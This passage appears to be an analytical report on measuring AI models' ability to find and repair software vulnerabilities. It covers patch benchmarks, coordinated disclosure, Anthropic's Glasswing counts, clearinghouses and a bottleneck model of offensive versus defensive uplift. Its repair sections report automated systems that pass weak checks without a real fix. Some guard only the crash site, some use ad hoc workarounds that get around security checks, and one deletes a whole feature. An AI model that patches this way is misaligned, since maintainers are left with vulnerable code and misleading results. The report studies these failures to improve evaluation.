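The maintainer could build a basic triage test from her own records by taking, say, 200 old reports, 20 of which described real vulnerabilities, and removing her verdicts. The model has to accept or reject each report, rate the severity of those it accepts, and rank them. She then counts both the false reports it accepted and the real ones it rejected, because a model that rejected everything would be right 90% of the time but miss every real vulnerability.

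Several features of such a test matter more than its size:

- It contains false reports and harmless bugs in roughly the proportion she normally receives, or she recalculates the results for that proportion.
- It includes real low-severity flaws, so that a model which calls everything urgent loses points.
- At least two people set the correct severity independently, without seeing the model's rating, and record where they disagree. The model shouldn't lose points for choosing either side of a reasonable disagreement.
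- The model gets only the information that was available when the report arrived.
- The score reflects the order of the queue. If she can handle five reports a week, she needs to know how many of the most serious ones are among the model's first five.

The maintainer's records don't show who can reach the hospital's server, so the hospital administrator's test should also present the same flaw in several installations, some exposed to the internet and some not, and give the model their settings and network plans. A model that gives the same answer for all of them hasn't judged whether the flaw is exploitable in his installation, even if its CVSS score is correct. The model should also be able to answer that the information is insufficient and name the missing fact, which the administrator can often look up in a few minutes.

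## Checking whether the model can also repair what it finds

Once the image library's maintainer has decided that a report describes a real flaw, she has to write a patch. The model that found the flaw looks like a good candidate to write it, because it has already worked out how an oversized row ends up outside the reserved memory. If models could always fix the flaws they find, a discovery score would also measure repair. How often they can depends on how strictly the evaluators judge a patch.

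### What counts as a repair

The library reserves 1,024 bytes for a row of pixels, and the crashing file specifies 4,000. Here are three invented patches, each of which stops that file from crashing the library:

- A patch that rejects rows of 4,000 bytes or more. A file with 2,000-byte rows still crashes the library.
- A patch that rejects rows of more than 500 bytes. No oversized row gets through, but neither do many ordinary pictures.
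- A patch that compares the row with the reserved space, but only in the function that reads the main picture. The function that reads thumbnails has the same mistake.

A repair has to block variants of the attack, keep the software working and reach every affected place. *SoK* (2025), a review of automated vulnerability repair, also requires that a patch introduce no new bugs.

Human developers often fall short of this standard. The review cites research that found about 12% of security patches defective, with 7% not fully fixing the flaw and 5% introducing a new one. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix that stayed incomplete for more than nine years. A malicious archive could make the Java library plexus-utils write files outside the folder it was unpacking into. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's full path starts with the folder's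 path. But if the folder was called "target", the path of a neighboring folder called "target_EVIL" also passed the check, so files could still be written there. In 2025 the developers changed the check to include the separator after the folder's name.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues turned the standard into a formula for CWE-bench, scoring each attempt as R = S × F. S is 1 if the patch blocks the exploits the evaluators wrote for the task, F is 1 if the program's functionality tests still pass, and each is 0 otherwise. The table applies the formula to their file server, assuming it has three unsafe ways to request a file.

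| What the model does | S | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the code alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Closes two of the three | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switches off downloads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Closes all three and keeps downloads working | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the two checks matters because an average would give half the points to a model that did nothing. The result still depends on the evaluators' exploits and tests. If they had written an exploit for only one of the three requests, a patch that blocked only that one would pass.

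### How often models fix the bugs they find

*CyberGym-E2E* tests both finding and patching bugs, using 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. The median project has about 613,000 lines of code. In the patch-only setting, the model gets a file that crashes the program and the crash log. In the end-to-end setting, it gets only the code and the tools to build it, and has to find a bug, write a crashing file and patch the program.

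The evaluators check each end-to-end run in four stages (whose labels have nothing to do with the S in CWE-bench's formula):

- **S1:** The model's file crashes the original program.
- **S2:** The same file no longer crashes the patched program.
- **S3:** The developers' tests of ordinary functions still pass.
- **S4:** The patch also stops the crash that the project originally recorded.

A run counts toward a stage only if it passed the previous ones. Reaching S3 counts as success, and S4 indicates whether the model fixed the recorded bug or a different one.

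Dividing S3 by S1 gives the share of what a model found for which it also produced a valid patch. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this is 10.6 ÷ 18.1, or about 59%. All results below come from runs limited to $10 and 90 minutes per task, with each model in its developer's own harness.

| Model | Tasks | Patch-only | S1 | S3 | Own finds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 615 | 77.4% | 18.1% | 10.6% | 59% |
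| GPT-5.2-Codex | 615 | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 615 | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 615 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 920 | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 920 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 920 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 97% |

When the newer models found a bug, they almost always produced a patch that passed. This is the best evidence for reading one discovery score as both offensive and defensive uplift. GPT-5.4 produced a crashing file in 67.9% of tasks. An attacker could use those files as a starting point, but in nearly all of those tasks a defender would also have had a candidate patch.

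The older models ran on the first 615 tasks and the newer ones on all 920, so the added tasks could explain some of the rise, but they can't easily explain all of it. If the newer models still fixed only 77% of the bugs they found in the original tasks but all of those they found in the 305 new ones, their overall rate would be about 85%, assuming they found bugs equally often in both groups.

The last column also differs from the patch-only score. Sonnet 4.5 fixed 77.4% of the bugs it was given but only 59% of those it found itself, perhaps because the search had used up much of its budget. GPT-5.4 did better on bugs it found itself (97%) than on bugs it was given (87.1%). The bugs a model can find are probably easier for it to understand than the average bug. The patch-only score is therefore more useful to a maintainer who wants help fixing bugs that other people report.

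The 97% covers only memory-safety bugs in C and C++ programs, and the median official patch changes seven lines in one file. The test also requires the model to fix only one bug. GPT-5.4 reached S4 in 22.2% of tasks, about a third of its successes. In the other two thirds, the recorded bug could still crash the program after the patch. The model didn't fail at repair in those cases, since nobody had told it about that bug, but the maintainer still has a vulnerable library.

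*CyberGym-E2E* also reports that a small fraction of successful patches were shallow, adding a check at the point of the crash but leaving the underlying mistake in place. It counts these patches as successes and advises users to review a model's patches before adopting them.

### Patches that pass simple checks and fail stricter ones

At S2, the evaluators test the patch with the same crashing file the model had when it wrote the patch, so a patch can pass by blocking only that file. Iranmanesh and colleagues use the term "oracle-reuse problem" for using the same evidence to guide a repair and to judge whether it worked.

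Near-perfect results are common when a repair is checked by whether it stops a known proof of concept. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports that an automated system patched all 23 flaws for which it had a working proof of concept. In every case the proof of concept stopped working with the patch and worked again without it. The paper cautions that this doesn't measure general correctness, and only 11 of the 23 flaws came from an independent project. Sometimes the judge isn't independent either. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a set-up for testing repairs to the programming language PHP in which the patched interpreter helped judge its own tests.

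#### Using the developers' new tests

When developers fix a bug, they often add a test that records how the program should behave afterwards. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used these tests to recheck patches from three repair systems. They collected 209 vulnerabilities from 20 projects and ran each system with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

One of the bugs was in PHP's range function, which lists the numbers between two endpoints. PHP crashed when one endpoint was the number 9.9 and the other was the text "0". It is supposed to convert the text to a number and count down from 9.9, and the developers' fix made it do so. A repair system instead made PHP reject the mixed input with an error. Its patch stopped the crash and passed every existing test, but failed the new test because PHP still couldn't produce the list.

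Across all the bugs, 2,952 patches stopped the original crash and passed the existing tests. Of these, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests. Yu and colleagues then read the other 1,702 and found 172 that got around a security or functional check with an ad hoc workaround. Counting those, 48% of the patches were wrongly accepted.

Some of the 1,250 may be safe patches that handled a bad input differently than the developers did. For example, a maintainer might accept a different error message, but not a range function that refuses valid input.

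CyberGym-E2E accepts patches in much the same way, by checking that the known crash has stopped and the existing tests pass. If 42.3% of GPT-5.4's accepted patches also failed stricter tests, its 97% score would fall to about 56%. This is only an illustration, because GPT-5.4 is newer and may make fewer such mistakes.

#### When the crash is far from the mistake

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. They chose bugs whose proper fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so a model can't find the right place just by following the report. They also moved old bugs into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code so that a remembered patch would no longer fit.

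The researchers ran each patched program on many variants of the crashing input. They also ran the project's own tests and compared the program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version. The table shows four of the eleven combinations of model and harness.

| Model and harness | Stops the original crash | Stops the variants | Preserves behavior | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
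| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

On average, the eleven combinations stopped the original crash 83.1% of the time but passed everything on only 45.3% of the tasks. For 67 of the 213 tasks, no combination found a solution. Raising the limit from $5 to $25 per task increased GPT-5.6 Sol's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, so the budget wasn't the main problem.

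The most common mistake was to guard against the symptom instead of fixing its cause. This accounts for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check. Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later when it tried to read them. A model added a guard where the crash occurred. Similar calls could still crash the program, and some that no longer crashed would silently use the wrong arguments.

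Other patches removed too much. In nDPI, which analyzes network traffic, a repair system prevented a memory error by deleting the whole feature that extracts information about encrypted connections.

The researchers reviewed the Codex patches that passed even the strict checks and judged that 7.1% of them left part of the underlying mistake unfixed.

PatchBench is harder than ordinary repair work because of how Shen and colleagues chose the bugs. In an older benchmark they examined, 92 of 300 bugs had fixes outside the functions named in the crash report. If GPT-5.6 Sol repaired those 92 at its PatchBench rate and every other bug correctly, it would repair about 87% of the 300. Its true rate on that mix could well be lower, because it may not repair all of the other 208 correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.3% on the older benchmark, but the evaluators tested its patches only against the original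 crash.

Memorization may also have inflated that score. About 22% of GPT-5.6 Sol's patches there closely matched the developers' published fixes. Some of these matches could be independent solutions, since a short length check can be written in only a few ways. On PatchBench, which uses altered code, the share of close matches fell almost to zero.

#### Attacking the patch before accepting it

The obvious way to find a weak patch is to attack it. Iranmanesh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write an exploit for each of 101 known vulnerabilities and then a patch to block it. The model then looked for another way to exploit the same flaw in the patched program. It succeeded in 41 of the 101 runs, although some of the new exploits may have been minor variations on earlier ones. The rate may be different for larger models.

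Each successful attack became a test that the next patch had to pass. The researchers scored the final patches on exploits that the model had never seen. On average, patches written in a single pass blocked 78.1% of the exploits that the official fix blocks, and patches that went through the whole process blocked 84.7%. The average cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09. Most of the gain came from attacking the patch, and the researchers couldn't detect a separate benefit from having an exploit before writing the patch.

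This adds support to Zhuo and colleagues' case for defenders with offensive skill. But the same model did both jobs, so it doesn't show that a stronger attacker writes better patches.

Such attacks can also help improve official fixes. In 40 of the 101 cases, the researchers found an exploit that appeared to work even after the official fix. The full process blocked 62.5% of these exploits on average, compared with 42.1% for a single pass. A model's imperfect patch can therefore still be stronger than the one a project released.

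### Finding and fixing without hints

The tests so far mostly involve memory errors, and PatchBench gives the model a crashing input. CWE-bench (November 2026) covers a wider range of flaws and provides no such input. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built its 250 tasks by inserting new vulnerabilities into real open-source projects in eight programming languages. The vulnerabilities are of 185 types, such as missing access checks, weak cryptography and unsafe handling of passwords. The model is told what the system is for and what kind of attacker to expect, but nothing about the flaws. It has one hour per attempt.

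The table shows average success rates over four attempts per task for six of the eleven models. The test has 100 public tasks and 150 private ones.

| Model | All 250 tasks | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 64.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 67.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 57.0% | 58.0% |
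| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 44.0% | 40.7% |

At least one model solved each of 230 tasks, and none solved the other 20. This is good evidence that the leading models can handle the whole repair, from searching the code to changing it, for many kinds of flaws.

They also suggest that results for memory bugs don't carry over equally to other kinds of bugs. The best score on C and C++ tasks was 75.0%, compared with 58.6% on Python tasks. The best model solved 79.5% of tasks on cryptography and secrets, but only 59.8% of tasks on logins and sessions and 58.3% of tasks on deciding which requests a program should trust. This may be partly because repairing a login page requires knowing who is supposed to have access, though the groups may also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

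CWE-bench reports only the final result, so readers can't calculate how often a model fixed the flaws it found. A failed attempt may mean that the model missed the flaw, found it but wrote a bad patch, or fixed only some of the affected places. Refusals also count as failures. According to Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, another test, ZeroDayBench, has five levels that differ in how much the model is told about each flaw. Comparing scores between levels could help separate finding from fixing, although ZeroDayBench has only 22 tasks.

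Like the offensive tests, CWE-bench has no tasks with sound code, so it doesn't measure how often the same models would make unnecessary repairs.

### Whether good finders are also good fixers

In the first group of *CyberGym-E2E* results, the models rank differently on finding bugs and patching them, which suggests that a discovery score can't stand in for a repair score. GPT-5.2-Codex found the most bugs (30.2%) but had the lowest patch-only score (58.5%). Opus 4.5 found fewer (24.9%) but had the highest patch-only score (82.3%). The $10 limit held back Opus in particular, so the difference in bugs found may partly reflect price. The 24-point difference in patching is far too large to be chance.

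Among the newer models, GPT-5.4 scored highest at both finding and patching. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by almost eight points at finding, while Opus led by 1.1 points on patch-only tasks. With 920 tasks, chance alone could easily produce a gap as small as 1.1 points, so it doesn't show which of the two is better at patching.

The leading models on CWE-bench are also too close to rank. Opus 5.5 is 2.9 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but the ranges for the top four models overlap in the statistical analysis by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. Gemini 4 Argon comes first on the public tasks and fourth on the private ones. The top four as a group are clearly ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is clearly ahead of GLM 5.3.

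GLM 5.3 comes last of the eleven models on CWE-bench, although it passed 85.3% of CyberGym's tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench. These offensive tests differ too much to rank the two models, but both results show that a model can score very high on offense and much lower on repair. BountyBench also found only a weak relation between exploiting and patching across its agents.

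A weak success check can also distort how models rank. On PatchBench, GPT-5 stopped the original crash 96.2% of the time, compared with 77.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly fewer tasks. Shen and colleagues treat this as a reversal in rank, but the difference in solved tasks is only about four out of 213, so it is safer to say that GPT-5's large lead disappeared.

### When a discovery score is enough

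How much a discovery score says about repair depends on what the defender wants the model to do.

| Claim about repair | Can a discovery score support it? |
|---|---|
| The model can draft patches for memory bugs it finds itself, and a developer reviews them | Yes, for recent models with enough budget |
| It can patch memory bugs that other people report | Only weakly; a patch-only score is better evidence |
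| It can repair flaws whose cause lies far from the crash | No |
| It can repair access, login or logic flaws | No |
| Its patches are safe to install without review | No |
| It repairs better than another model | No |

The positive answer in the first row also depends on a suitable harness. On PatchBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2% of the tasks in Codex but only 29.6% in RoboDuck, a system built for a government-sponsored repair competition. RoboDuck sometimes ended a run without producing a patch.

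A reviewer who knows the code can catch mistakes that automatic checks miss. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert judgment as usually reliable but too slow for today's backlogs. For a defender who can't review every patch, a strict repair test matters more than the discovery score.

A test also has to cover all the versions that need the fix. The hospital may run last year's version of the image library, where the code for the same function is slightly different. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) tested systems that adapt an existing fix to another version of a program. The best system, PortGPT, produced a patch that blocked the exploit and passed the developers' test in 36 of 45 cases. PortGPT started with someone else's fix and the file to change, so the result provides little evidence about whether it can devise a new repair.

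The maintainer can test repair with the 20 old bugs she restored to see how many the model finds. She already has a correct fix for each one, and probably the tests she added with it. After the model has written its patch, she can:

1. run the crashing file and her usual tests;
2. run the tests she added with the real fix, which the model hasn't seen;
3. have a second model, or a tool that generates variants of the crashing file, attack the patch for a fixed time;
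4. open a large set of ordinary pictures with the model's version and her own repaired version, and compare the results;
5. check whether the patch covers every function that her own fix changed, or makes those changes unnecessary.

For a new bug, she has no repaired version to compare with. Shen and colleagues suggest using the unpatched program instead. That comparison is weaker because a correct patch may change some behavior on purpose, so she has to decide whether she wants each difference.

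## Following a fix through disclosure and installation

Even if the model's patch for the image library passes all of the maintainer's checks, it still has to reach the hospital's server. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* describes much of the work in between as coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the process of gathering information from finders, sharing it with the people who need it, and telling the public about the flaw and how to deal with it. The repair tests described so far don't cover any of this work.

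### From a private report to an updated server

An outside researcher with a correct patch for a library can't release it himself, because only the maintainer and the people she trusts can change the library. He sends it to her privately so attackers don't learn about the flaw before the fix is released. She has to review a stranger's code with some care before releasing it and publishing an advisory.

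Many users get the library from someone other than her. A Linux distribution builds its own package of it, and the company that makes the hospital's scanner software may ship a copy inside its product. Each has to adopt the fix and release an update. Tuskira estimates that one flaw in the image-processing program ImageMagick can spread to 18 or more downstream packages, Help Net Security reports. The hospital administrator then tests his update, since a stricter length check might reject pictures that used to open, and waits for a night when he can restart the server.

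| Step | Who acts | What AI could speed up | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | Finder, sometimes a coordinator | Writing the report, spotting duplicates | A contact who reads it and trusts the sender |
| Review | Maintainer | Explaining and testing the patch | Authority to change the code |
| Release | Maintainer | Building the new version | The decision to ship it |
| Advisory | Maintainer or coordinator | Drafting, listing affected versions | Agreement on severity and timing |
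| Downstream packaging | Distributions and product vendors | Finding products that contain the library, adapting the patch | Each vendor's decision to release an update |
| Testing | Administrator | Writing and running tests | Approval to change a working system |
| Installation | Administrator | Finding machines that still run the old version | A time when the server can be offline |

Even the first step, disclosure, can be delayed if those who find a vulnerability need permission to share it. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Anthropic relaxed its rules so that Glasswing partners could share findings with open-source maintainers, government agencies and other firms.

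Tuskira, a security company, estimates that testing an update to an ordinary software package commonly takes two to six weeks, and that three to five months pass between the private report and an installed fix. These figures are not measurements of real installations. They also don't separate time spent working from time spent waiting for approval or a maintenance night, so we can't tell from them how much of the delay AI could remove.

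Administrators also have more updates to install. Epoch AI found that 21 major organizations published more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026 as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The hospital can install many updates in one restart, but somebody still has to test them.

### Project Glasswing's patch counts

Since May 2026, Anthropic has published a dashboard that tracks the bugs its Claude models find in open-source software. The table compares the first count with Anthropic's count from November.

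| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported bugs with a known patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

The share of reported bugs with a known patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

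Some findings are not reported to maintainers right away. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 valid, but only 1,862 reports had gone out after such a review. Duplicates account for some of the difference. Anthropic also says it lacks the capacity to report many of the bugs it has confirmed.

Getting an answer from maintainers is less of a problem. They had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports by November, and in Tuskira's analysis of the spring data, the median reply time was about five hours. Replying takes far less work than reviewing, testing and releasing a patch.

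Maintainers seem to have fixed the worst bugs first. In May, Anthropic counted patches for 75 (14%) of the 530 reported bugs it classed as high or critical severity. That leaves 22 patches for the other 1,066 bugs (2%). The overall patch rate of 6% therefore understated progress on the serious bugs.

### How far to trust the percentages

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. First, many reports were recent, and maintainers had 90 days before Anthropic would publish. Second, some maintainers had fixed bugs without an advisory, so Anthropic had to search for those patches with Claude and probably missed some. Third, some maintainers really were overloaded. Several said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

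By November, the 90-day window explained less of the low patch count, because every report in the May count was more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches were for those 1,596 reports, only 39% of the reports would have a patch. The true maximum may be somewhat higher because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, but the repair rate would be high only if silent fixes were very common.

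Some reported bugs will never get a patch because they aren't real. Outside reviewers had checked only 467 of the 1,596 reports from May, although Help Net Security describes all of them as verified. Anthropic sent maintainers the other 1,129 without review, at their request, and warns that reports sent this way may include false positives.

The count can also make the program look more effective than it is. Anthropic counts a bug as patched if a fix appears after its report, even if another finder prompted the fix. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found several cases where a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, which suggests that other people were finding the same bugs.

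Schneier wrote in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the findings and that there was "something fishy about the data." He didn't identify an error, and overloaded maintainers would explain much of what puzzled him. Garrity objected that the public ledger listed 27 fixed findings although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories, and that ten undisclosed findings were already past the 90-day deadline. Anthropic withholds identifying details until a bug's disclosure window closes, which may explain the gap between the ledger and the advisories.

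The missed deadlines continued. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days on serious bugs that had passed the 90-day limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The extension is considerate towards maintainers, but it makes the published deadline a poor guide to when a bug will become public.

### Owners who fix their own code

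While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Companies using Claude Security patched over 2,100 in three weeks. Like Mozilla, they were fixing their own code, but they used a model that Anthropic considers less capable at finding the hardest bugs. Across 281 open-source projects, 97 vulnerabilities were known to have been patched after about nine weeks of reporting.

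The weaker model's users fixed the most bugs, so a difference in skill at finding bugs can't explain this. The owners could skip or shorten several of the steps in the table. A company that scans its own code doesn't have to find a contact, persuade a stranger that the report is genuine or agree on a publication date. Its managers can tell paid engineers to stop other work and fix the bugs. If the code runs only on the company's own servers, it doesn't have to wait for outside packagers or customers either. Mozilla depends on people updating their browsers, but it controls both the code and the release.

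The maintainer of the image library may have the same authority over her code as Mozilla has over Firefox, but she has much less time, and other people decide how quickly reports arrive. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message from Jeremy Stanley describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports to the projects he works on, whose maintainers already use language models to develop fixes.

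The comparison doesn't give a repair rate for owners, because Anthropic hasn't published how many bugs Claude Security found. It also doesn't give the severity of the 2,100 bugs that users patched, and easy fixes may make up much of that total. The largest Glasswing figure is the more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities that about 50 partners found in their software in a month, but Anthropic gives no total for those fixed. Some of these owners may have long backlogs too.

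### Patches that inform attackers

Releasing a fix can put users who haven't installed it at greater risk for a time. Anyone who reads the image library's patch can see which check was missing, and the hospital's copy still lacks that check. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* notes that AI lets attackers work out exploits from patches. ExploitBench measures much the same skill.

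Without an advisory, attackers could still read the changed code, and the administrator would have no reason to hurry. Finders therefore usually disclose that the flaw exists but hold back the technical details for a while. For example, under its *90+30 policy*, Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, gave vendors 90 days to fix a bug and, if they did, waited 30 days after the patch before releasing details.

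These windows are now shrinking. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new limits for bugs that the company reports from January 1, 2027:

- Maintainers have 30 days for high- and critical-severity bugs and 45 days for others, with a possible 14-day extension if they are making progress.
- Bugs that attackers are already using have a 7-day limit.
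- After a patch, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45.

Project Zero now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not a fix exists, and plans to cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Because the publication date is fixed, a vendor that releases a patch late leaves its users less time to install it. If a patch came out on day 20 of a 30-day window, the hospital would have ten days before the details appeared, which is less than Tuskira's shortest estimate for testing.

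The case for shorter disclosure windows is that another model may find the same bug. Anthropic argues that this is increasingly likely, so keeping a bug private for three months no longer protects users as well as it did. Waiting for a patch can be dangerous in any case. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) cites the security company Mandiant, which said in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. That average can only include flaws that had exploits, so it doesn't describe the typical bug.

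Critics answer that a deadline doesn't give a volunteer more hours. ITPro quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects some maintainers to "burn out and give up." Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious bug dates from the program's first months and excludes bugs that were still unpatched, so it is weak evidence that 30 days is generous.

Deadlines have worked well at lower volume. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that vendors fixed 96.9% of 1,927 issues within 90 days or a two-week grace period. It had sent those issues over more than four years, slightly more than one a day, often to large companies with security staff. Anthropic's total grew by about 21 a day between May and November. The older record is therefore weak evidence that volunteers can meet a 30-day limit. Anthropic also promises in its policy to agree on a sustainable pace before sending many findings to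 one project, which may help volunteers more than the exact number of days.

### Clearinghouses

A clearinghouse collects reports from many finders, removes duplicates and passes the rest to the people who can act on them. The US government launched one called Gold Eagle in July 2026, under an executive order from June. The White House (2026) lists the Treasury, the Department of War and CISA as the agencies involved. According to its launch statement, which gives no numbers, Gold Eagle has already begun to take in and prioritize vulnerabilities.

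CISA described the software more concretely in August. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it takes in AI-generated reports, validates them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, an existing platform that CERT/CC uses to work with vendors. Participation is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes the program as a way to coordinate, not an order to fix flaws.

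Gold Eagle could therefore help most at the beginning of the table, by sparing the maintainer ten copies of one report, and near the end, by telling hospitals which update matters. It can't release the maintainer's patch or schedule the hospital's restart. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure expert whom Cybersecurity Dive interviewed, sees value in removing duplicates and routing fixes to everyone affected. But she doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts, and warns that a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities would be an attractive target. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard expects most finders to keep going to maintainers first.

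The program also depends on legal protection for companies that share information. An official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. When Gold Eagle started, those protections were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

The Linux Foundation launched Akrites in June with about 20 founding members. *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes it as a shared security response team for critical open-source projects. If Akrites considers a lone maintainer's library critical, the team's help may be more useful to her than a better-sorted queue.

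### Testing coordination

An ordinary benchmark could test some of the work in the table. Evaluators could give a model a set of old reports and check whether it recognizes duplicates, or give it a patch and ask which products contain the faulty code. But evaluators can't learn from a simulation whether real maintainers would trust the model's reports, or whether a hospital would agree to restart its server.

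Measuring how long a fix takes to reach users requires following real bugs. To make part of this process visible, Willis (2025) announced that Google's Project Zero would publish the affected product and the reporting date within about a week of each report, without technical details. CyberScoop quotes his hope that this will make it easier to track the time between the first report and the fix reaching a user's device.

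A trial could take 200 confirmed vulnerabilities, randomly assign half of the affected projects to receive AI help with coordination, and handle the others in the usual way. Researchers would then follow every bug for the same period, say 180 days, and record:

- the date of each step, including for reports that nobody answers;
- how many known vulnerable installations remain after 30, 90 and 180 days;
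- how often an update breaks something and an administrator removes it;
- how many hours maintainers and administrators spend;
- whether details leak or attackers use the flaw before users install the fix.

The dashboard percentages mix reports from last week with reports from last spring. Following every bug for the same length of time avoids this problem. The second measure is the hardest to collect. Researchers can scan internet-facing servers, but they would need the hospital's cooperation to learn what runs inside its network, and organizations that agree to take part may be better run than those that don't.

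A clearinghouse that serves everyone at once leaves no untreated group for comparison, but it can still record how long each step took before the clearinghouse began operating. Moussouris urges Gold Eagle to establish such a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped."

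## Finding which side's bottleneck the capability relieves

The hospital administrator can restart his server only one night a month. If a new model finds flaws ten times as fast as the old one, he still has only that night to install the fixes. A thief who has spent weeks looking for a way in may immediately benefit from the same model.

The difference between offensive and defensive uplift lies in each side's bottleneck, the stage that limits the pace of the whole process. To find it, an analyst lists the stages of one actor's work, up to the result that actor wants. For each stage, the analyst estimates how long a case takes (including waiting), how much labor and money it requires, and how many cases the actor can handle in a month. The analyst then checks whether the tested skill speeds up the bottleneck.

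Rough estimates are often enough, because work piles up in front of a bottleneck. If the image library's maintainer has three unread reports and 60 confirmed bugs without a patch, she needs help writing patches, and a model that finds more bugs would only add to her backlog.

### Calculating the gain

When different people handle different stages and can't easily swap jobs, the whole pipeline runs at the rate of its slowest stage:

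rate of the whole = the smallest capacity of any stage

A hypothetical software vendor can find 10 bugs a month, triage 25, patch 8 and release fixes for 12, so it fixes 8 a month. If discovery becomes ten times faster, the vendor finds 100 bugs a month but still fixes only 8, because it can't patch any more than that. A hypothetical criminal group can find 2 usable flaws a month, write 5 exploits and carry out 20 break-ins. Each break-in needs a new exploit, so the group manages 2 attacks a month. With the same improvement in discovery, it finds 20 flaws and manages 5 attacks, because it is now limited by how many exploits it can write.

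A different formula applies when one person or team does all the work and can spend the time saved at one stage on the others. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The denominator is the time the job now takes, as a share of the time it used to take. The part 1 − f takes as long as before, and the part f shrinks to f/s. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law.

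Suppose an attacker spends 70% of the effort on discovery, a defender spends 20%, and a model makes discovery ten times faster. The attacker's job now takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the old time, a speed-up of about 2.7. The defender's job takes 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 of the old time, a speed-up of about 1.2. The table shows the results for other improvements in discovery.

| Share of effort spent on discovery | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
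|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |

However good the model gets at discovery, this defender can't gain more than a quarter.

Discovery skill could just as well favor defenders, if they spend a larger share of their effort on discovery than attackers do. A ransomware group that reuses published exploits may spend 20% of its effort on finding flaws and the rest on getting into networks and extracting payment. A team of auditors that searches code and reports flaws to the vendor may spend 70% on discovery. The same model with the same score would then give the auditors a 2.7-fold gain and the ransomware group a 1.2-fold gain.

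The share f comes from the actor's own work, and s comes from a comparison with the tools the actor already uses, so neither can be read from the score. An analyst who is unsure of f can try a range of values. If discovery becomes ten times faster, a share of 60% gives an overall speed-up of 2.2 times, and a share of 80% gives 3.6 times.

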